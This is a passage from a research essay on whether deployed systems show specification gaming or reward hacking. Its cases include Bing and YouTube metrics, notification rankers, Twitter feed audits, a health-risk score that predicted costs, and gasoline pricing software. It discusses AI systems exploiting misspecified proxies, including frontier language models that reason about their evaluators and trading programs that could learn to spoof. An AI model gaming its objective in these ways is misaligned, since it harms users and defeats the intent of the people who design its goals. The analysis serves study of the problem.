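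A list of AI systems that exploit their objectives can reasonably leave such cases out, but they may still be proxy failures by the ranker. If a ranker trained on clicks fills its results with posts written to attract clicks, and user satisfaction falls below what the previous ranking achieved, the ranker meets the definition in *Correlated Proxies* regardless of who wrote the posts.

#### Trading programs

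Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel before anyone can fill them, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. If a programmer wrote the spoofing into a trading program, the program is doing what its owner intended. The spoofing exploits other traders, whose programs use the visible orders as a proxy for real demand. This is an adversarial Goodhart effect for those traders, and regulators consider it market abuse. Hill explicitly excludes crime from gaming, which she thinks of as opportunism within the rules.

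It would be different if a program told only to maximize profit had learned to spoof on its own. Most firms would say they had wanted lawful profit, but the objective didn't specify that it had to be lawful. This is close to the boat race, where the reward also omitted something the designers took for granted. But if the owner knew about the spoofing and was content to keep the money, the program achieved the intended objective and violated only what lawmakers intended. Researchers have used simulated markets to study whether learning programs learn to manipulate markets in this way.

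Knight Capital is much easier to classify. On August 1, 2012, the American brokerage firm began using new software that its staff had failed to install on one of eight servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the new code reused a flag that switched on an old, disused function on the eighth server, and that function kept sending orders to the market without registering that customers' orders had already been filled. Knight mistakenly traded hundreds of millions of shares in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

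Knight's enormous loss isn't specification gaming by any of these definitions. No proxy went up, the program wasn't learning, and it followed neither the letter nor the intent of its instructions. The flash crash is closer to gaming because it involved a poor proxy. But the selling algorithm had no way to discover a trick, so the crash counts only if gaming doesn't require discovery.

### The dispute over the word

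AI researcher Lilian Weng takes a broad view in *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Weng, 2024). Her examples of reward hacking "in real life" include social media recommendation and the pursuit of watch time on a video site. The list includes the 2008 financial crisis, on the grounds that people tried to game the financial system, so her usage doesn't require an AI system. Drawing on earlier work, she also mentions an advertising system in which feedback reinforces itself until the winning ads take everything.

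Thomas and Uminsky discuss recommenders under the heading that metrics "can, and will, be gamed", but in their examples outsiders do the gaming, with fake clicks, reviews and followers. They treat reward hacking as a subset of the problem that concerns an algorithm's internal behavior, while they focus on mixtures of human and algorithmic behavior. They support the claim that reward hacking and failures in these mixed systems have a common cause, but they don't claim that both should have the same name.

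Some sources define gaming narrowly. Krakovna's admission rule excludes results that are only suboptimal, Hill requires an agent that discovers something and exploits it, and *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* describes reward hacking as reinforcement learning agents exploiting gaps in a misspecified proxy. A narrow definition has practical advantages. If every shortfall counted, the unavoidable regressional effect would make almost every machine learning system a case, and a count would be uninformative. A narrow definition also separates problems with different remedies. An engineer can often close a loophole, but a poor metric has to be replaced with a better one, and an externality requires someone to change the owner's incentives.

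The problem with the narrow usage is the word "discovery". If gaming required deliberate discovery, most of the classic examples would no longer count, including the boat. The boat agent circled in the lagoon because training made whatever scored well more likely, not because it set out to cheat. Training does much the same to a ranker that learns which headlines people click on. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* describes past reward hacks as mostly accidents that models came across while trying out different behaviors, whereas recent language models often reason about how someone will evaluate them.

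A better reason for treating feeds differently is that their operators may know about the gap. The boat agent surprised OpenAI's researchers. A platform that gives replies a high weight may find after a few weeks that quarrels are spreading. If it then keeps the weight because replies are good for business, the quarrels that follow result from the company's decision. The feed could behave the same way before and after the company finds out, but its earlier behavior is easier to call gaming. An outsider who sees only the feed can't tell when the company found out.

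Safety researchers have added to the confusion by treating these industries mostly as places where something might go wrong. Skalse and colleagues write that unintended outcomes "can be catastrophic" in algorithmic trading and content recommendation, but they open with the boat, a circuit that picked up signals from nearby computers, and universities that turned away strong applicants to look selective. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) lists spoofing under "hypothetical examples", along with software that earns its reward through addictive interfaces. Traders had been spoofing for years by then, though the hypothetical example is an AI system that learns to spoof because of its reward.

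Laidlaw and colleagues are an exception. They state that reward hacking already causes harm in the real world, cite six works in support, and name recommenders as a field where hand-designed rewards have led to bad experiences for users. But they test the definition on three simulators, a toy grid world and a language model. A more recent survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes reward hacking as a structural instability of systems aligned through proxies. That description is broad enough to include a feed, but the survey is about language models.

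A strict definition therefore explains some of the missing cases better than others. It rightly excludes Knight Capital, spoofing that a person programmed, and most manipulation by publishers. There is less reason to exclude a feed like ranking B, which raises its proxy but leaves users less satisfied than before. A platform can check whether such feeds exist by surveying users during an A/B test and comparing both clicks and satisfaction under the new and old rankings.

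## What companies' own experiments on live users have shown

A few large internet companies have published A/B tests in which a proxy metric rose while the product got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a test at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave one group of users very poor results. Queries per user rose by more than 10 percent and revenue per user by more than 30 percent.

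When a bug made Bing return poor results, people who couldn't find an answer searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked better by comparison. Bing's executives had made share of all search queries and revenue per search their two top long-term goals, and the bug looked like a great success on metrics like these. Kohavi and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, expected users to switch to a competitor if the poor results continued.

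They then worked out which part of the query count Bing should want to increase:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session is a stretch of searching that ends with 30 minutes of inactivity. Suppose each user has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20 queries. If bad results raise the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises by 10 percent to 22. If annoyed users later come back only 8 times a month, the total drops to 17.6. A short test can end after the rise but before the drop. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key metric for judging experiments. Kohavi and colleagues wanted queries per session to go down, as long as users found what they came for.

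A programmer's mistake produced the bad results, so no algorithm discovered this exploit. The case still shows that queries and revenue per user are hackable in the sense that Skalse and colleagues defined. It also shows that a company can act as the optimizer, since Bing would have launched the bug if it had launched every change that raised revenue per user in a test.

A similar problem did reach customers at Amazon. Linden (2012) recalls on his blog that, while he worked there, pop-up ads won A/B tests and stayed up for months. Amazon took them down once staff could show that the ads were reducing customers' long-term happiness, and revenue with it.

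### Ads that people learn to ignore

Google had a slower version of this problem with the ads on its search pages. People gradually stop paying attention to ads if the ads are poor, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. A short test of showing more ads measures the extra clicks but can end before users have learned to ignore the ads.

In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe how they measured this learning. One group of users got a new version of the ads, usually for about three months, while another group kept the old one. Both groups then saw the same ads, so any remaining difference in how often they clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier.

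The drawback was that nobody saw a result until the end. The researchers therefore added another group that got the new version, drawn afresh each day from users who otherwise saw the old one. On any given day both groups saw the same kind of ads, but only the original group had weeks of experience with the new version. Comparing the two let the researchers see the learning while it was happening.

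Across ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved toward a new level along a curve of roughly this form:

$$\Delta(t) \approx \Delta_\infty \left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

The ten had different eventual changes $\Delta_\infty$ but the same time constant $\tau$. If $\tau$ were 30 days, 37 percent of the eventual change would have appeared after two weeks and 95 percent after 90 days.

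*Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the conference paper on the same research, attributes the learning to the quality of the ads that people had already seen or clicked. In 2011, Google changed its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, but they don't quantify either benefit. Over those months they tracked people's willingness to click on ads, which is a behavior and only an indirect measure of satisfaction.

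### YouTube's switch from clicks to watch time

YouTube's 2011 recommender is closer to the boat race, because a learning system was maximizing the wrong number. According to Business Insider, engineers applied machine learning to the recommender and set it to maximize clicks. Views surged, which seemed like a success until the team studied what users were doing.

YouTube later illustrated the problem with a tennis fan who wants highlights from Wimbledon. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but it shows somebody in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking, and so on, and each video counts as a view even though it isn't what the fan wanted.

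In March 2012 YouTube announced, in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, that time watched would become more important than clicks. Views immediately fell by 20 percent, according to YouTube's later account of its recommendation system. YouTube claimed in 2012 that total viewing time across the site had increased immediately. But according to a trade-press report, Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, total time fell along with views, while the average time per video rose from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. YouTube had better data, but it also had a reason to present the change favorably. Neither source describes a control group, so other changes to the site could explain part of either result.

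Watch time also had faults. The engineer who wrote YouTube's later account admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore began asking some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and it counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Most people don't answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. The recommender now uses these predictions alongside clicks and watch time, which is probably an improvement, although predicted ratings are also proxies.

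YouTube's click-maximizing recommender fits the usual description of specification gaming about as well as many entries on Krakovna's list, even though the people who made the misleading thumbnails share the responsibility. YouTube explained the problem publicly six years before she published the list, so neither confidentiality nor weak detection can explain why it is missing.

### Notifications

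Phone notifications are a clear example of why a short-term proxy fails. A user can't open a notification that never arrived, so a system that maximizes immediate opens would send everything it can, however small the chance that the user is interested. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) argue this about Twitter, where they worked, in *Should I send this notification?* They add that annoyed users may turn notifications off, delete the app or learn to ignore it.

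Their alternative was to maximize opens over time:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i y_i\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if the user opens notification $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that gives later opens less weight. Suppose a notification has a 5 percent chance of being opened, but sending it makes the user 1 percentage point less likely to open each of the next ten. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected loss of 0.059 opens exceeds the expected gain of 0.05, so the system should not send the notification. With $\gamma = 0$, the system ignores later opens and sends it.

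O'Brien and colleagues estimated from past data how a run of opened or ignored notifications changes a user's later behavior, and used these estimates to decide when to send notifications. In an A/B test on Twitter, the new system sent fewer notifications than the existing one and had a higher open rate, while engagement on the platform stayed the same. They add that opens are "still not the true objective", since a person can open a notification and get nothing from it.

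Instagram found a different fault in the same kind of proxy. It had been sending daily digests to the users most likely to click on them, and many of these users were so active that they would have seen the content anyway. Meta (2022), which owns Instagram, describes an experiment that dropped each eligible notification at random with a probability of 50 percent. From the results, its engineers trained a model to predict how much a notification would raise the chance that a user was active:

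$$u_i = \Pr(\text{active} \mid \text{sent}) - \Pr(\text{active} \mid \text{dropped})$$

An advertiser has the same problem when it pays for purchases that would have happened anyway. Instagram sent substantially fewer digests with the new model, and engagement did not decline.

A single test can move two proxies in opposite directions. *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis* (2022) compares a new way of timing notifications with a control and with an older model based on badge counts, the numbers on an app's icon. Together, the two comparisons imply that the older model raised visits to the notification page by about 4.6 percent over the control and lowered the click rate by about 1.9 percent. The paper suggests that users may have had a worse experience under the older model, though a company that recorded only visits would have seen an improvement.

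Companies have kept finding such problems. In *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025), Meta reports that models trained on engagement could send people too many notifications about the same friend or the same part of the app. Its engineers penalized repetition. A notification scoring 0.30 might lose 40 percent for repeating a friend and then half of the remainder for repeating a part of the app, which would leave it at 0.09, below a non-repetitive notification scoring 0.12. Meta says the change significantly reduced the number of notifications and raised the click rate, but gives no figures. Clicks had been part of the original objective, so the higher click rate doesn't show whether people were more satisfied.

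*HGenPush* (2026) reports that developers at the video app Kuaishou added signals about what people watched to a notification model that had learned only from clicks. Time spent playing videos from notifications rose by 0.43 percent, and the share of videos watched to the end rose by 0.90 percent. Clicks alone had evidently left out some information about which videos people would watch. All the reported measures are still actions in the app, much like the watch time that YouTube adopted in 2012.

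### Holdouts and satisfaction surveys

Much of what companies know about longer-term effects comes from experiments that they haven't published themselves. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a daylong workshop with 18 participants from seven large platforms, several universities and a research institute. Companies typically test a feature for one to two weeks to decide whether to launch it. Teams may also have goals for the next 6 to 12 months, which the company measures against a long-term holdout.

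Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps some users out of all of them to measure the combined effect. Twitter has kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016. These users saw about 38 percent fewer posts per day than other users, one of several results suggesting that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back.

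This is some evidence for the view that gaming is rarer in deployment, because people can stop using a feed they dislike. The group with the chronological feed also saw about 8 percent more "marginally abusive" posts, as a share of what they viewed. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ranking for engagement, since Twitter's normal ranking also used measures of quality.

Another Facebook holdout kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer quality measures. After a month, this group was more active than everyone else by most metrics and saw about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years it was less active. The figures come from leaked documents and a journalist's book, which Cunningham and colleagues cite. YouTube saw a similar reversal when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had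 recovered and was higher than in the holdout group.

Kohavi and colleagues had looked for reversals at Bing, and they wrote that they knew of no experiment in which a statistically significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction as users got used to a feature. They therefore saw little value in continuing a test that was significantly negative after a couple of weeks. That advice may be sound for most changes to a search engine, but if YouTube's three-week result was significant, following the advice would have meant bringing the tabloid videos back.

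Even a long holdout usually measures retention, or whether people keep using the product. This can miss regret among people who return out of habit. Some companies ask users directly, but at the two platforms that reported testing changes with satisfaction surveys, most ranking changes had effects on the answers that were too small to detect reliably. Surveys about individual posts are more common, and five of the seven platforms used them. One platform used models to predict the answers, but the predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation.

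Many workshop participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to be of lower quality, and some considered this an important problem. YouTube partly disputes this in its account of its recommender, saying it has seen no evidence that "borderline" videos are more engaging on average. Both claims could be true, since platforms and their definitions of quality differ.

### Why slow failures are hard to detect

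Often a company measures only the proxy, or several proxies that share the same fault. At Bing, one change made pages slightly slower after a click, and recorded clicks went up even though users hadn't clicked more. Some browsers cancel the message that records a click when the user leaves the page, and the delay gave more of these messages time to arrive. Kohavi and colleagues saw several experiments in which a delay made a change look better than it was. The error came to light only because somebody thought to compare browsers.

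Twitter's older notification system sent a message only if the predicted chance that the user would open it was above a threshold. Staff had chosen that threshold through a series of A/B tests, which O'Brien and colleagues say took so much effort that Twitter rarely repeated them. If a change elsewhere in the system made the threshold wrong, staff might not notice for a long time, if ever.

Some failures also affect the holdout group, the users kept on the old ranking for comparison. If a new ranking favors clickbait, publishers will write more of it once most users have that ranking, and the holdout group will see those articles too. Suppose average satisfaction was 7 out of 10 before the launch and is now 6.5 in the holdout group and 6.4 among everyone else. The experiment shows a loss of 0.1, although average satisfaction outside the holdout group has fallen by 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues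 note that the long-term experiments on chronological feeds measured effects on viewers but not on the people who produce posts or on other users.

A past experiment can also affect a later comparison. A bug at Bing gave some users a very bad experience, and three months later their behavior still hadn't fully returned to normal. If the company had assigned those users to the control group of its next test, the new version would have looked better than it was.

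Even when the comparison is clean, small effects need enormous samples. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a user is still active after a month, the usual rule for the number of users in each group is

$$n = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2},$$

where $p$ is the starting rate and $d$ is the change to detect. This gives about an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of that size, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The 16 is a rounded value of $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, in which the 2 reflects the random variation in both groups.

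If 80 percent of users normally stay, detecting a fall of one percentage point takes 25,600 users per group, and detecting a fall of 0.1 points takes 2.56 million. If the company instead surveys users about satisfaction, which also starts at 80 percent, and one in a hundred answers, it must ask 2.56 million users in each group to detect even the one-point fall.

Bing (2013) described tests with about 10 percent of its users in each group. On a platform with 100 million users, groups of that proportion would have 10 million users each, enough to reliably detect a fall in retention of about 0.05 percentage points. Suppose the platform tests a hundred changes, each of which would reduce retention by 0.02 points. Each test would have about a one in five chance of detecting the fall. If the company rejected the twenty or so changes it detected as harmful and launched the rest, retention would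 fall by about 1.6 points in total, assuming the losses add up. Comparing a holdout group of only 10,000 users, who receive none of the changes, with 10,000 ordinary users would usually reveal that loss.

Running a test for longer doesn't always make its results more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that for sessions per user, the metric they most trusted, precision hardly improved over a month, because differences among users grew faster than the average. The company has to put more users into the test from the start. Engagement is often easier to measure, as with X-Rec's tiny gain on TikTok. A test can therefore establish a tiny gain in engagement, the proxy, but fail to detect a larger loss in satisfaction because of noise.

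### What companies know and what they publish

Companies surely detect more of these failures than academics do, since they have the logs and can assign millions of users at random. Some also look for results that are suspiciously good. In a later textbook with the same title as the 2012 paper, Kohavi describes a Bing test that set off an alert within hours because revenue was too high. Such alerts usually indicate a serious bug, such as double billing or a page that loads only ads. In this case, revenue really had risen by 12 percent, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States, without significantly hurting the main measures of user experience.

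A similar alert could catch a system that games revenue if the gain is sudden and large, but a recommender that becomes slightly more repetitive every month wouldn't trigger one. Testing also filters out many bad ideas, since only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. However, it doesn't filter out harmful changes that raise the chosen metric.

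Companies are better placed than outsiders to detect these failures, but they don't necessarily publish them. Cunningham and colleagues often attribute a finding to "multiple platforms" without naming them or giving numbers, and they acknowledge that much of the practice remains private. Bing and Google published unusually detailed accounts, while Meta's two posts about Instagram describe the faults and remedies without saying how large either was. If confidentiality hides many cases, it probably does so largely through omissions like these.

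The published failures are also a poor sample because fixing the problem nearly always helped the company or did its business little harm. Google says that showing fewer mobile ads helped its business, and Twitter and Instagram sent fewer notifications without losing engagement. A company that found its users were less satisfied but more profitable would have less reason to fix the problem and very little reason to write about it.

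The engineers who do publish write for other engineers. Kohavi and colleagues present the Bing bug as one of five "puzzling outcomes" and use it to explain how to choose an evaluation metric. Hohnhold and colleagues offer a method for measuring user learning, and YouTube told video makers how to adapt to its new ranking. None of them calls the failure specification gaming or reward hacking, so a search for those terms would probably miss all three accounts.

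## What outside researchers have measured in deployed systems

Researchers outside a company seldom see a deployed system's objective function, the quantity its developers built it to predict or maximize. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) were an exception. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, they worked with a large academic hospital and obtained the inputs, outputs and objective of a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care.

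### A health score that predicted costs

The algorithm was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, so that a care program could offer them dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hospital, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and a score above the 55th prompted the patient's doctor to consider the program.

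The algorithm took a year of insurance claims, leaving out race, and predicted how much the patient's care would cost the following year. Sicker people generally cost more, so cost seemed a reasonable proxy for need. Obermeyer and colleagues checked it on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They counted a score $R$ as unbiased for an outcome $Y$ if patients with the same score had the same average outcome in both groups:

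$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}]$$

This was roughly true for cost but not for health. In the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. At the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year, so an accurate forecast of cost understates how ill they are. They probably cost less because they face more barriers to care and have less trust in it.

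The best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualify from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The researchers simulated this by replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it until patients at the margin were equally healthy. A better algorithm might not raise the share that much. When the researchers trained three new algorithms in the same way on the same data, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group if the algorithm predicted total costs, 21.0 percent if it predicted avoidable costs and 26.7 percent if it predicted chronic conditions. Because only the target differed, this is unusually direct evidence that the choice of proxy caused the gap.

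Human review corrected little of the racial disparity. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Enrolling patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health among those with similar scores would have given 26.9 percent. This is evidence against the view that gaming is rarer in deployment because people check what the systems do.

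The manufacturer had no contact with the researchers until they had finished. It then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess to 7,758. The manufacturer already had the data to find this, but it had apparently never compared scores with health by race, which confidentiality doesn't explain.

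It is debatable whether the case counts as gaming, partly because nobody measured whether patients did worse than they would have under the hospital's next-best method. The program was also partly meant to save money, and cost was a better proxy for that purpose.

### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users wanted

Outside researchers studying social media feeds have had much less to work with. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter in February 2023 without the company's help. They recruited 806 users to install a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feeds. They also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. Users then answered questions about both sets in a random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like these.

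The tweets picked by the algorithm expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much the answers normally vary), and more hostility toward the other political side, by 0.24. These differences alone don't show a failure, because users may like angry tweets and have no other way of asking for them. To settle this, the study asked users what they wanted to see. They rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones, but rated its choices across all tweets slightly higher, by 0.06.

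Twitter's own tests had shown that ranking kept people on the platform longer, so for political tweets engagement rose while users' stated preference fell, much as critics of engagement optimization would expect. For the feed as a whole, both rose, though stated preference rose only very slightly.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference, picking the ten tweets each user most wanted to see from the roughly twenty that user had rated. These feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Stated preference is also a proxy, and a platform that optimized it could end up with more one-sided feeds.

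### Experiments that changed people's feeds

Comparing two sets of tweets doesn't show how a feed affects people over time. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed the political content people saw and made them less engaged, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes.

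Gauthier and colleagues thought that switching an algorithm off might be the wrong test, so they also tested switching one on. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The researchers, who did not work with X, randomly assigned users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Among the 4,965 who finished, those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. The opposite move had no significant effect on either.

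One likely reason is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would keep seeing after going back to a chronological feed. If so, an experiment that only switches ranking off will underestimate its effects. But only 24 percent of users had started on the chronological feed, and people who choose it may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The shift in opinion is also a proxy failure only if X wanted its feed to be politically neutral, and outsiders don't know whether it did. Switching the algorithm on or off had no significant effect on well-being or on affective polarization (hostility toward the other party's supporters).

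In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) left the platforms' algorithms unchanged and altered their output with a browser extension. For six months around the 2024 US election, the extension reordered or removed some of the top 30 to 50 items in people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, or added new ones. The 9,386 participants got either the platforms' own ranking or one of five alternatives. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and insults down, and another added news from reliable sources.

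Across the five alternatives, affective polarization fell by only 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly because of two alternatives that added posts from accounts they didn't follow. The ranking that moved insults down reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experiences.

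These effects may be small because the extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people posted. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a shorter experiment on X, in which an extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down. Stray and colleagues put its effect at 2.1 points on the same scale, so the two results are similar in size.

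The alternatives also changed how long people spent on the platforms. If a platform already maximized time spent, an outsider's changes should reduce it. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but it rose by 0.32 on X. X may have been maximizing something else, such as replies, or maximizing time and doing it badly, and the experiment can't distinguish between these.

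William Brady, a psychologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues got around this problem by writing their own algorithms for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. In their experiment, described in Northwestern's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), 2,000 American users spent eight weeks around the 2024 election on one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in chronological order, and one that limited the influence of extreme users.

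Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it. It also led people to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but didn't significantly change how they posted, liked or shared. After the election, people on the feed that limited extreme users said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. The researchers could attribute these differences to the ranking because they knew exactly what each feed ranked for. But Bluesky's users lean left, and an algorithm built to resemble those of X and Meta may not behave like the originals.

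Engagement ranking raised the amount of angry political content on both Twitter and Bluesky, so that finding looks fairly solid. The evidence that it leaves users worse off is much weaker. Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, switching X's algorithm on or off made no measurable difference to well-being, and Stray and colleagues' changes to three platforms left people slightly less happy with those platforms.

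### Advertising and gasoline prices

Researchers can get some access to an advertising system by buying ads. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) examines how Facebook decides who sees an ad once the advertiser has chosen its content, budget and target audience. Even when an ad targeted a very broad audience, Facebook could show it disproportionately to some groups. The ad's budget and content both contributed significantly to this skew.

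The paper attributes the skew to market effects and to Facebook's predictions about which ads are relevant to whom. If an advertiser wants to reach men and women equally but other advertisers bid more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will go mostly to men, even if the platform predicts that it is equally relevant to both. Alternatively, the platform may predict that men are more likely to click and show them the ad more often for that reason. This second case is closer to the usual idea of gaming, because the system is pursuing its proxy instead of what the advertiser wants, whereas the skew in the first case comes largely from other advertisers' bids.

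Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) had even less information when they studied German gasoline prices in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, because they didn't know which stations used pricing software. The software became widely available in Germany in 2017. The researchers looked for stations whose pricing behavior changed abruptly. For example, a station that suddenly starts changing its prices much more often may have installed the software. Most of the abrupt changes they found came around the time the software spread.

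A second difficulty was that stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those that do may have been heading for higher profits anyway. The economists therefore used adoption by a brand's headquarters as an instrument, a variable that makes a station more likely to adopt but is assumed not to affect its profits in any other way. They found that adoption increased margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs.

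In a 2021 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues reported that margins rose after stations adopted the software, but only at stations with local competitors. If the software helped mainly by forecasting demand, stations without competitors should have gained as well. Their earlier working paper found that in areas with just two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 percent when both did. That figure predates the published article and may have been revised.

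Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four economists, concluded that the software may have softened competition. But nobody outside the industry knows what it was optimizing. It may have learned that undercutting a rival is unprofitable, or it may have matched every price cut so quickly that cutting became pointless. Either could raise margins when both stations use the software. If the owners wanted higher profits, the software did what they intended, though drivers paid more for fuel.

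### Why the objective is hard to infer

Showing that optimizing a proxy caused a bad outcome requires changing the proxy while keeping the rest of the system the same. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had the data to train new algorithms, and Brady's team could because it wrote its own. The other researchers could compare outcomes with and without ranking, or with and without pricing software. But a ranked feed differs from a chronological one in more than its engagement weights, so researchers can't attribute even the extra anger in Twitter's feed precisely to those weights.

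Twitter released code after Milli and colleagues' audit, which let them describe its ranking in general terms, but they still couldn't vary the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues point out that platforms can also change an algorithm during an experiment without telling anyone. The chronological feed used for comparison isn't entirely independent of the ranking either, since it includes accounts that people followed after the algorithm showed them.

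Obermeyer and colleagues write that without an algorithm's training data, objective function and prediction method, "we can only guess as to the actual mechanisms". Unless a company volunteers this information or has to disclose it, outsiders can usually measure a harm but can't tell whether the objective caused it.

### The same problem under different names

The table lists the words that the researchers use for the problem, along with what they knew about the objective.

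| Research | System | Words for the problem | Knowledge of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obermeyer and colleagues | Health-risk score | Racial bias, label choice | Observed directly |
| Northwestern University | Feeds built for Bluesky | Amplification | Chosen by the researchers |
| Milli and colleagues | Twitter's feed | Amplification, stated and revealed preferences | Known in outline |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's feed | Political effects | Known in outline |
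| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X | Polarization | Assumed to be mainly engagement |
| *Discrimination through optimization* | Facebook's ad delivery | Skew, discrimination | Inferred from who saw the ads |
| Assad and colleagues | Gasoline pricing software | Weaker competition | Unknown |

Some of these terms are close to those used for specification gaming. In machine learning, a label is the quantity an algorithm learns to predict, so "label choice" means choosing a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues also use "problem formulation", which means turning a vague goal into something an algorithm can predict. Rudner and Toner would call the result a gap between the ideal and the design specification. But *Science* published the paper under economics, and the paper's title mentions only racial bias, so someone searching for reward hacking would be unlikely to find it.

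The other terms are further from specification gaming. Clark and Ershov use "collusion", a matter for competition lawyers, in discussing stations that share a software supplier. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) describes a browser-extension study in terms of engagement and welfare, as economists tend to. Milli and colleagues chose "Social Media", "Ranking Algorithms" and "Stated Preferences" as their keywords. Each vocabulary suits its own field, since a regulator can act on discrimination or collusion but has no rule against specification gaming.

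These fields overlap somewhat, however. Anca Dragan, who helped write the definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies*, is a co-author of the Twitter audit. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an AI safety group at Berkeley, funded that audit, and Jonathan Stray works there. At least some safety researchers therefore knew about this work. They probably had no reason to submit it to a list of clear hacks, because a difference of 0.18 standard deviations makes a weak anecdote.

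Timing also limits how much the vocabulary can explain, because most of these studies appeared after Krakovna's list had nearly stopped growing. Of the research in the table, only the 2019 papers on the health score and Facebook's ads came out early enough for her to have added them before then.

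## What simulated markets and simulated users can show

Most of the evidence on whether trading programs learn to manipulate markets comes from simulations, partly because a researcher who builds a simulated market writes the program's objective and so knows what the program was optimizing. The researcher can also rerun the same market without the program or with a different objective, which is impossible on a real exchange. Firms keep their trading programs private, and many countries prohibit market manipulation, so a researcher can't try it on real traders.

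A simulation can show that an objective rewards a harmful strategy and that a learning program can find that strategy. Simulations can only make it more or less plausible that a deployed program has found it, depending on how closely they resemble real markets and users.

### Learning to manipulate prices

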